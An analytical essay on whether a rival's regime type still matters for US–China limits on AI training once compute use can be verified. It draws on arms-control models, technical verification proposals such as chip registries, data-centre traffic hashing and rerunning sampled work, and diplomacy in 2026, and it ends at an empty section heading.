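# Whether regime type still matters for AI restraint once compute use can be verified

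## The question and why it has become practical

A state that keeps an agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence loses ground if its rival secretly breaks it, a problem long familiar in arms control. Many proposals would limit compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, because large amounts of it require chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders might be able to observe. A government that could confirm a rival's compliance this way might no longer need to care what kind of government the rival has. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether democracies keep agreements better than autocracies do. They can draw on a long record from the nuclear age, but no rival powers have yet tried to verify a limit on AI.

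Suppose the United States and China agree to cap each training run, the long computation in which a developer builds a model from data, at 10^27 operations. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the figure is only an illustration. A modern AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed. Running at 40 percent of that speed, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the cap in about 290 days, and a cluster of 400,000 in about 72 days. Each government therefore has three things to measure: the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

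Suppose also that each side can measure the other's compute well, though not perfectly. American analysts notice that a Chinese data centre has drawn power for three months in a pattern that fits training. Beijing replies that the site was running a chatbot for several hundred million users. The question is whether Washington would have good reason to judge this episode differently if China were a democracy, and whether a democratic China would have been more willing to let inspectors in to settle it. Beijing is also unsure whether the next American president will honour the agreement this one signed.

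### The terms

AI restraint here means that a state keeps to an agreed limit on developing or using advanced AI, whatever its motive. A government that stays under the limit out of conviction and one that does so for fear of exposure both count as restrained. Restraint does not guarantee safety. As Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proof that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train does not show that the number was the right limit.

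Monitoring is collecting information about what a state is doing. Verification is judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether the state is complying. In the example, taking the power readings is monitoring, and deciding whether the data centre trained a forbidden model is verification. Officials with views about China have to make that decision. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of compute are what their owners say they are and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The assumption that "each can measure the other's compute" is much more plausible for declared uses, because an inspector can't learn anything about an unknown building from a meter in a known one.

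Regime type is whether a state is a democracy or an autocracy and, where it matters, which kind of autocracy. The simplest classifications count a state as a democracy if voters choose the government in competitive elections that the incumbents can lose, and as an autocracy otherwise. The Polity dataset instead scores states from −10 to +10, and researchers commonly treat a score of 6 or more as democratic. The V-Dem project sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. Many scholars follow the political scientist Barbara Geddes in classifying autocracies by whether a ruling party, the armed forces or one person holds power. China is a party regime on this scheme, although scholars dispute how far Xi Jinping has turned it into a personal one. The distinction matters because party colleagues or generals can sometimes remove a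 leader who blunders, while a personal ruler has usually made sure that nobody can remove him.

### Three answers

On one view, a rival's politics don't matter if monitoring is good enough, because a government that would catch any serious violation in time to respond doesn't need to guess at the other side's character. Much technical work on AI verification reflects this view. Baker and colleagues want methods that would work even against states determined to hide violations, whether democracies or dictatorships. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a commentary from September 2026, uses the example of a cap on training compute and presents the main obstacle to a slowdown as a lack of verification, since signatories who cannot check on one another will assume the others are cheating and do the same. Among political scientists, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman come close to this view in *Why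 Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). In their formal account, agreement depends on what inspection reveals and what it puts at risk, and the form of government plays no role.

The contrary view, that regime type would still matter, is older. Woodrow Wilson told Congress in April 1917 that no autocratic government could be trusted to keep faith within a partnership for peace. Charles Lipson gave the idea a modern form in *Reliable Partners* (2003), which attributes the credibility of democratic promises to open debate, orderly succession, elections and constitutional limits on leaders. Applied to compute, the argument is that verification depends on politics at three points.

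Even when compute use can be verified, a government must still decide whether to admit inspectors and whether to cheat. A ruler who governs partly by controlling information gives up more by admitting foreigners who ask questions and talk to staff than a government whose press already does both. Cheating is also riskier where an opposition party, a court or a disgruntled engineer might expose it. The likelihood of exposure affects the monitoring itself, because three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They note that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A state that can frighten its engineers into silence has made whistleblowing less useful as a check.

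Regime type could also affect how governments interpret unclear evidence. Two analysts with the same power readings can reach opposite conclusions if one starts out believing that autocracies cheat. Even if that belief were false, a government that held it would act on it, and an honest autocracy might not be trusted.

The case for democratic reliability has weak spots. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that elites in many autocracies can also punish a leader who backs down from a public commitment, so differences among autocracies matter as much as the difference between autocracies and democracies. Elections are supposed to hold leaders to their commitments, but they can also bring in new leaders who abandon them. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 after a change of president, even though the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),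 which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the terms.

That episode leads to a third family of explanations, in which something else causes the apparent effect of regime type. The cause may be weakness. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) shaped the realist school, held that a state's position among the other powers explains more than its internal make-up. By that reasoning, any state that is behind will hide how far behind it is, whoever governs it, and open up when it has less to fear.

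Another candidate is regime security, meaning a ruler's safety from being overthrown rather than the state's safety from attack. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) explains nuclear choices by how leaders planned to stay in power. Leaders who relied on trade and foreign investment had more reason to give up the bomb than those who relied on economic isolation, and both groups included autocrats. The last candidate is political volatility, meaning domestic change, such as a new leader or mass unrest, that makes a state's future policy harder to predict. Vaynman has argued elsewhere that upheaval inside a rival can make an agreement with it more attractive, because a government unsure of its adversary's future policy has more use for the information an agreement provides.

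Regime type and weakness are hard to separate as explanations in the case of China, which matters most. China is a one-party state, and it is also behind in chips, "probably many years behind" according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in November 2026. If Beijing refused American inspectors, either explanation would fit.

### Where talks stood in late 2026

By early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had accepted a limit on training. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year. In Washington in September they set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would call for its use. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because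 he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, by Bessent's account, the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the US Commerce Department had just tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Another meeting was due in Miami in mid-December. Six countries and ten companies signed a French-led declaration of 9 November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which said that results were urgently needed in verification and other areas. The United States and China did not sign, although Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign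 Macron’s Paris Call* that Bessent took part in the discussion. Two weeks later, in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

None of this amounts to verified restraint. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres asked the Security Council the next day for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". Such methods concern what AI systems can do, and a government can test its own models thoroughly without showing whether it has kept a promise to another government. Guterres had come closer to addressing verified restraint in September, when he warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not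 solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The year's diplomacy does not divide neatly by regime type either. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. Bahrain, a monarchy whose king appoints the government, signed the Paris Call, and the United States did not. China's weaker position explains Xi's stance at least as well as principle does, because the side that trails gains most from a limit that binds both. But urging safeguards and signing declarations demand little of a government. Neither obliges it to open a data centre to foreigners, which is where regime type is supposed to make a difference.

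The verification tools are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in their checks on large-scale AI, by which they mean the use of thousands of chips for several months. They also expect that states could get around checks built into or attached to chips until engineers make substantial progress. Any agreement in the next few years would therefore rest on partial evidence, which is when a state's beliefs about its rival have the most room to influence its judgment.

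### What arms control can and cannot teach

No verified AI agreement exists yet, so the nearest evidence comes from arms control. Rival states have bargained for some seventy years over who may inspect what, and in that time some democracies have deceived inspectors while some autocracies have welcomed them. Both kinds of government have also varied in how strong the state was and how secure its rulers felt. This variation makes it possible to separate the effects of regime type, state strength and rulers' security, which are hard to tell apart by looking only at present-day China.

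*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), an essay by the nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and James McKeon, argues from this record that although technical limits have constrained nuclear verification, the primary obstacles have been political, both domestic and international. Panda and McKeon expect the same for AI. If they are right, better instruments alone will not make a rival's politics irrelevant. That does not show that regime type matters, however, because political obstacles can include a weak state's fear of exposure as well as an autocrat's love of secrecy.

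They also complain that writers on AI conflate two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and looks for the diversion of material that could go into a bomb. Under arms control treaties, states agree to rules and check each other's compliance. Those checks may be highly intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the network of stations that detects nuclear tests. Both kinds of verification are relevant to a US–China cap on training. The parties would be two great powers, as in arms control, but the inspectors would monitor commercial data centres with mostly innocent uses, which is closer to the IAEA's work.

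The main limit of the analogy with nuclear arms control is that cheating might matter more in AI. Many of the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow rested on rough parity. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Hiding 50 more would have added about 3 percent to a side's arsenal without bringing it any closer to disarming the other, so governments could live with some doubt about compliance. But if one secret AI training run produced systems that sped up all later research, the cheat might be too far ahead to catch before the other side had decided what the evidence showed.

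For a given chance that the rival cheats, the expected loss from trusting it is proportional to the chance of missing a violation multiplied by the damage a missed violation would do. If that damage is a hundred times greater, a government that used to accept a 10 percent chance of missing a violation would need to cut it to 0.1 percent to keep the same expected loss. Where instruments cannot detect violations that reliably, the government has to rely on its judgement of the rival, so regime type, or beliefs about it, may matter more for AI than the nuclear record suggests. Higher stakes could also make regime type matter less, because a prize large enough to tempt any government to cheat would shrink the difference between democracies and autocracies.

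How much this limit matters depends on whether a lead in AI would be decisive, which nobody knows. If a rival can copy an advance within months, one hidden training run gives little advantage, and the lessons of arms control between evenly matched powers apply fairly well. If it can't, the more useful precedents may be countries that had few or no nuclear weapons when the question of inspection arose. A first bomb changes far more for such a state than one more does for a superpower that already has a thousand, so its neighbours tolerate less uncertainty about what it is building.

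## When inspection can replace trust, and when it cannot

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often both gain by agreeing to avoid them, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can end the secrecy by letting its rival inspect. If monitoring exposes cheating at once and the rival can respond, they write, "there is no need for trust", even between states with hostile aims. Explaining why arms control is rare therefore requires explaining why states so often refuse inspection.

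They answer with a game between two states that bargain over disputed issues worth 1 in each period. The arming state can secretly build a new capability, which in an AI agreement would mean training above the cap. The monitor can respond with anything from sanctions or counter-arming to invasion or support for a coup. In each period the monitor either takes one of these actions, which ends the game, or offers a division of the disputed issues. The arming state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it rejects the offer, conflict follows. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms, and the monitor may then receive a signal of the investment. If the investment succeeds, both states know immediately, because the newly armed state wants to bargain from its new strength.

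Without an agreement, the arming state invests in arms, and the monitor either tolerates this or fights. Under an agreement, the monitor offers the arming state better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it detects cheating.

### A deal without inspectors

The monitor may see enough through national technical means: satellites, sensors and other monitoring that needs no consent from the other side. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal can then hold if, and only if,

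δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right side is the arming state's expected gain from cheating for one period. λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret effort succeeds, and k is the cost of that effort. W is what the arming state could secure once armed, and V is what it would get if the deal collapsed before then. δ (delta), a number below 1, is the weight the states give to the next period relative to this one.

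The left side is the arming state's expected loss. S is the surplus, the total value the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict under the deal. The monitor can offer up to all of S as a reward for compliance. τ (tau) is the chance that the monitor detects an arming effort that has not yet succeeded. The expression in square brackets is therefore the chance that cheating becomes known within the period, through either success or detection.

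With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 1 and W − V = 6, the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.05 = 0.49. If national technical means detect a secret effort with probability 0.2, the left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.252. Cheating is then the better choice, so no deal is possible. If the detection probability is 0.7, the left side rises to 0.657 and the deal holds. The break-even probability is just over 0.49, so a monitor that misses half of all attempts in a period can still deter them.

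The economist Li Gan reaches a similar result for AI in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. In Gan's worked example, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter it. A government that tried anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, which may be more risk than its rival will accept.

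Both results depend on how fast a cheat can succeed. Coe and Vaynman assume periods short enough that little arming can happen before the monitor reacts. If λ rises from 0.1 to 0.15 in the example, the detection probability needed for a deal rises from 0.49 to 0.82. At 0.2, even certain detection is not enough, because the left side of the condition is 0.9 and the right side is 1.03. Gan's argument suggests that λ would rise during an AI pause, so monitoring that was adequate when the parties signed may become inadequate. Both countries keep adding chips while they comply, which lets a secret programme catch up faster the later it starts. One launched at the start of the pause would take 12 months, while one launched two years later would take under six.

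### What changes when inspectors arrive

If national technical means are not enough, the arming state can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if the inspectors learn only whether the state is complying, some level of inspection short of perfect will always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, cheating on a deal would lead to the same events as having no deal. The state would arm, and the monitor would see this and respond as quickly as it would have without one. Neither side therefore loses any military advantage by making the deal, and both save the expense of a race.

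In practice inspectors learn other things too. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may show how to attack the base, and an inspection team may include spies who recruit informants. This is the transparency–security trade-off: access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. A deal with inspectors must therefore meet two requirements. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, which is the condition above with the higher τ that inspectors provide. It must also reveal so little that the monitor would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned:

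1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what the monitor could get by starting a conflict while the other state is open to inspection. The right side is the value of the disputed issues over all periods, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The left side adds what each state could get by openly breaking the deal. The monitor could attack using what it had learned, and the arming state could expel the inspectors and start arming. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the states divide before either can act. If the sum exceeds 10, no division of the disputed issues will keep both states in the deal.

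The earlier figures fit this condition if no deal means immediate conflict, worth 6 to the monitor and 3 to the arming state, and if the arming state could secure 9 once armed. The surplus is then 10 − 9 = 1, and W − V is 9 − 3 = 6, as before. We now assume that inspectors raise the detection probability to 0.7 and that access shifts some of the value of a conflict from the arming state to the monitor.

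| Value shifted to the monitor | Expected loss from cheating | Expected gain from cheating | Sum for the second condition (limit 10) | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.657 | 0.49 | 9.59 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.657 | 0.517 | 9.86 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.657 | 0.58 | 10.49 | No |

In the last row M is 7, and the sum is 1 + 0.9 × 7 − 0.05 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3) = 10.49. Inspection still deters cheating, since 0.657 exceeds 0.58. The deal fails because the monitor would do better by exploiting its access. The arming state foresees this and keeps the inspectors out, even if it has no intention of cheating.

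Less intrusive inspection sometimes solves the problem. Access that caused a shift of only 0.4 and detected cheating with probability 0.6 would satisfy both conditions. Coe and Vaynman think Washington and Moscow found such an arrangement for their 1987 missile treaty. They also use the trade-off to explain why negotiations failed with Iraq and between the world wars. An outside inspectorate that reported only on compliance would avoid the trade-off if both sides trusted it to be impartial and to keep out spies.

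With inspection, the monitor no longer has to trust the state it inspects, but that state has to trust the monitor not to use what it learns. When both states can arm, as the United States and China can, each has to trust the other in this way. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to that case in an online appendix and find that a severe trade-off for either side is enough to prevent a deal.

### How much inspectors would learn from AI data centres

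Specialists disagree about how severe the trade-off would be for AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) relate it to two properties of a technology: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the rest of a country's forces. When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is used everywhere, inspectors need extensive access and learn a great deal from it. They call this combination a "dead zone". Five of the 24 weapons technologies they studied fall into it, including drones and cyber weapons. The only notable agreement covering any of the five, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.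 Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too.

That forecast concerns military AI systems, which inspectors would have to examine from the inside. A cap on training requires them to count chips and operations, which may reveal less. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, argues that controls on AI in general will probably fail but that a limit on superintelligence alone could succeed. Building superintelligence would take enormous data centres that satellites can already see, and a government could keep its military AI at other sites. The argument weakens if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

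In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places AI data centres between these extremes. They are easy to find, but the same cluster of chips may serve a chatbot, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. An inspector who checked chip counts, network traffic and workloads could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Governments can reduce this trade-off in advance by keeping military work out of the buildings they expect to open to inspectors.

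Better instruments will not necessarily help. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The technology of verification*, verification and intelligence gathering use the same tools. For a similar reason, Vaynman (2021) warns in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that technologies that improve monitoring do not always make agreements easier. Daley adds that a government has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might infer from records it hands over today. In the model's terms, a new instrument can raise both τ and M.

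### Where regime type could enter

Coe and Vaynman link the openness of a society to what its rivals can see. Any other connection between regime type and these conditions is interpretation.

An open society may leak enough information to raise τ without inspectors. In the example, national technical means detect cheating with probability 0.2. If newspapers, planning records and talkative employees raised that to 0.5, a deal would barely hold without inspectors, at 0.495 against 0.49. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect open rivals to reach agreements with each other more easily than with closed ones. But openness is not the same as democracy, since a democracy can train a model in a classified facility and some autocracies leak more than others.

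An open state also has less to lose by admitting inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's comparison, a state that censors the news and has its army run the sites has more to lose from the same inspection than one with a free press and civilian-run sites. By this reasoning, a closed autocracy needs more inspection to convince its rivals and also has more to lose from it.

A ruler who fears a coup loses even more. The model covers part of this loss, because a coup with foreign backing is one form of the conflict that access makes easier to win. But it assumes that the monitor gains at least as much from access as the arming state loses, which is not true of a ruler who could lose power, or his life, over information worth little to the foreign government. The model also omits harm that access does in peacetime, for instance by showing generals or dissidents how weak the ruler's position is. Suppose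 that harm lowers the ruler's payoff by 0.05 in each period, a twentieth of the value in dispute. Over time it uses up half the surplus, and even certain detection can no longer support a deal, because the left side of the first condition is 0.45 and the right side is 0.49. The ruler would refuse inspectors even though he did not intend to cheat and his rival did not intend to attack.

That effect depends on how secure the regime is, however, and a ruling party with a firm hold on power might feel little of it. Military weakness has a similar effect. A democracy whose forces are weaker than its rivals believe also gives them an advantage by admitting inspectors, which worried British officials between the world wars. In the model, an insecure autocrat and a weak democracy could look identical because M rises by the same amount for both.

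The monitor's regime type could matter too. If a legislature or a court can stop a government from exploiting what its inspectors learn, M is lower and the inspected state has less to fear. Lipson's case for democratic promises would then apply to the inspecting country as well as the inspected one. But the players in the model never leave office, so it cannot capture the risk that a new president will discard a predecessor's assurances.

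The model's assumptions about information also leave no reason to treat regime type as a clue to a rival's intentions. Each state knows the other's costs, prospects and preferences, and the only thing it can't see is whether the other is secretly arming. The model's signals can miss a violation but never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the nature of their results, although a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain because an honest state may be punished. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent in each period, an honest state has about a 40 percent chance of at least one within ten periods. Both sides also receive the same signal and read it the same way, so the model rules out the imagined dispute over the Chinese data centre, in which both governments accept the same power readings but interpret them differently.

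## How a limit on AI training could be checked

To settle the imagined dispute over the Chinese data centre, the two governments would need records that both accept and an agreed way of testing them, because power readings alone would not be enough. Daley sketches an agreement that would provide for this. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations and let the other side monitor it. This is weaker than a cap, because each country could still train models as large as it liked provided its rival had warning. Daley thinks it plausible only while both sides doubt that a short lead would become permanent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to restrict both the size of training runs and dangerous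 AI research. Checking either agreement would mainly involve establishing how much computing each country's chips did and what it was for.

In Daley's scheme, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run by both countries would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond.

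In writing on verification, the prover is the party that must show its computing was permitted, and the verifier is the party that checks. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts. The verifier must confirm that declared work took place as described, that this work obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no hidden data centres. A prover that wants to cheat will choose whichever part the verifier does worst. If the verifier would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden site only 30 percent of the time, a careful prover will hide a site and face a 30 percent risk of being caught, which better checks on declarations will not raise.

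### Counting chips and looking for hidden sites

Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that few factories can make. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, counts fewer than two dozen plants that could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use, and judges that engineers could build a registry of advanced chips without new research. The registry would give each chip an identity and track it from factory to destruction. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier test such records by checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips. Location checks built into the chips could help. Baker and colleagues also note that declaring where chips are is less sensitive than declaring what they compute, and that Washington and Moscow once told each other where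 their nuclear bases were.

The count would have to be accurate. At the speeds assumed earlier, about 80,000 chips could reach 10^27 operations in a year. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. An inventory that omitted 2 percent of that year's shipments could miss enough hardware for a forbidden training run. Chips sold before the registry existed would be even harder to trace. A verifier would also need some way to monitor factories on the prover's territory.

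If the verifier cannot account for all the chips, it has to look for places where the missing ones might be running. At a little over a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, 80,000 chips would draw around 100 megawatts. Satellite images can show buildings and power lines on that scale, and infrared images can show the heat they give off. But the computing might not all be in one place. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that developers will learn to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on machines on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by the standards of the leading laboratories, but if the technique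 works for larger ones, satellite images will reveal less and the verifier will depend more on the chip count.

### Recording what a data centre does

At a declared site, the verifier can use hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip, or devices attached to it, that report or limit how the chip is used. Features inside the chip give the fullest view of its work, but the verifier has to trust hardware that the prover may have designed, made or altered. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies for protecting computations. They estimate that replacing 4 million insecure AI chips would cost $120 billion. They therefore focus largely on separate devices that both sides could examine and that engineers could add to existing data centres.

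A power meter is the simplest of these, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone only weakly constrain estimates of how much computing took place. Combining several kinds of measurement works better when the operator cooperates. In research that Ansari reviews, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use, network traffic and chip activity. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator trying to evade detection. Even with honest operators, an error rate of 5 percent would produce about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 permitted jobs.

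A more informative approach is to record the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. For each batch of data, the device would compute a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. The verifier would receive only the hashes, from which nobody could feasibly work out the data, while the prover would keep the data itself. Months later, the verifier could pick a hash and ask for the data behind it to be tested. If the prover had altered the data in the meantime, it would no longer match the hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment because it fixes the prover's account at the time without revealing it.

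Whoever builds the device could rig it, so Cankaya and colleagues' design avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so the prover can confirm that the verifier's equipment is sending out only hashes, and the verifier can watch the prover's equipment in the same way. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to one before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the design would work for data centres with more than 100,000 chips. They have simulated it in software but have not yet built or tested the device.

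Records of the traffic entering and leaving a data centre would not show what its chips did in between. Monitoring this traffic is meant to stop the party being checked from getting the results of secret work out. It works only if there is no other route out, which someone has to check by inspecting the building. Even the permitted traffic could carry information hidden in a model's answers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a fully used data centre of 200,000 chips could leak a large model this way in under three days.

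### Re-running a sample

To close that gap, the verifier must check that the recorded answers are exactly what the declared model would have produced. The natural test is to rerun the work and compare the answers. Until recently, honest reruns often failed to match, because chips round at each step, so the total depends slightly on the order in which they add the numbers. Verifiers therefore had to accept approximate matches, which meant some cheating could go undetected.

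*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of these differences are predictable. The verifier needs to know the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. With that information, a program running on ordinary processors reproduced the calculations of a small language model. For one of the two main kinds of component in the model, the program matched every intermediate value on four types of Nvidia chip. For the other, it matched all 71 million values compared in a test on a text of 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models process). The differences that could not be predicted came from a few operations whose order varies unpredictably from run to run. Most modern software for running models avoids these operations.

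Cankaya tested finished models while they were running, not while they were being trained. Training can involve more of these unpredictable operations, though developers can replace them with predictable ones, and some already do. For now, the result is more useful for confirming a claim like Beijing's, that a site was serving a chatbot, than for confirming the size of a declared training run. To check the chatbot claim, a verifier could sample the recorded conversations and test whether the declared model gave those answers.

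The sample need not be large. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier re-runs *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, re-running 3,200 records at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding a false one. Cankaya estimates that this kind of checking would take between three and 275 server processors, or at least ten times as many once the overhead of imitating the chips is included. A forbidden training run would usually make up a larger share of the records. A country with a million declared chips, running all year at 40 percent of full speed, would perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations. A training run of 10^27 operations would be 8 percent of that, and if each record covered an equal amount of computing, about 40 random re-runs would give a 96 percent chance of finding part of it. With ten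 million chips, the number of re-runs rises to about 400. Checking enough records is therefore a minor obstacle at declared sites, though this calculation covers only computing that was recorded.

The prover will not hand over conversations and models for its rival to re-run on its own computers. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. The prover would send encrypted data there, and computers would check it against the earlier hashes, repeat the work, apply the agreed tests and release only the result. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the verifier supplies and secures the computers while the prover controls what information leaves the room. The verifier may also have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help design biological weapons, for example, contains dangerous knowledge, and a prover that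 saw the questions could train a model to pass.

### Inspectors, interviews and development times

These systems would still need inspectors to examine the recording devices, check for tampering and confirm that the building has no unmonitored cable. Ansari considers physical inspection ready for use now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. On-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors examine a facility on the inspected state's territory, would also be the usual way to follow up a mismatch in the records. Interviews with engineers could reveal contradictions with the declarations, although Baker and colleagues point out that this depends on whether those involved can lie without being caught. Whistleblower channels have some of the same weaknesses.

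Harack and colleagues consider evidence from personnel too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, but useful as a second check that governments could set up quickly. These estimates suggest that the technical methods would take longer.

| What has to be developed | Estimated time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration version of the traffic recorder | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
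| Devices attached to data centres, in general | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
| A full system for checking rules on data-centre computing | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| New checking features inside chips | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more years to spread widely | Earlier research cited by Ansari |

A system that can withstand a major intelligence service requires much more work than a demonstration, so the short estimates in the table are a poor guide to when a treaty could rely on these devices. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. An agreement signed in the next year or two would therefore rely first on chip counts, inspections, interviews and national intelligence. Domestic politics would matter more at the start, because a government can influence what its employees tell an inspector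 much more easily than it can alter a hash its rival already holds.

Checks also need to be fast enough to catch a training run before it ends. Daley points out that a system gives no warning if it discovers a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model. A yearly audit would be too slow for a cluster that could reach the cap in 72 days, and a months-long dispute over access to a site could outlast the run. Daley wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with closer inspection and could extend to a loss of market access.

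### What a correct count would miss

Even if all of this worked and each government knew exactly how many operations the other had performed, neither would know how capable the other's AI was. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^26 in two years. Its developer could then train it without declaring anything, and a hidden site would need 20,000 chips instead of 80,000. The parties could lower the threshold, but that would bring more companies and buildings under inspection.

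A finished model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computing on each answer, so some gains require no large training run. Daley therefore treats training compute as a useful near-term warning sign rather than a permanent measure of capability. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do. Restrictions on research, such as those in the superintelligence proposal, address better algorithms more directly but would be harder to check, because an algorithm takes up almost no physical space.

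A count of operations also doesn't distinguish a military model from a commercial one. This partly helps Daley's agreement, because the same threshold applies to both and the verifier doesn't have to decide which is which. But it becomes a problem when the verifier asks to visit a site. Early missile control shows how much a technology's physical form can matter here. In 1964 American negotiators proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked to inspect Soviet space-launch sites too, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch facilities for missiles and space flight. Moscow refused the inspections. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so Washington could tell them apart from a distance and stopped asking for inspections.

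AI hardware has not separated in this way, since the same cluster can still do civilian and military work. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could verify before the armed forces moved them to secret locations. The secrecy might protect a military site from attack, but inspectors would then need confidence in equipment they could no longer visit.

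### Whether private checks would reduce spying

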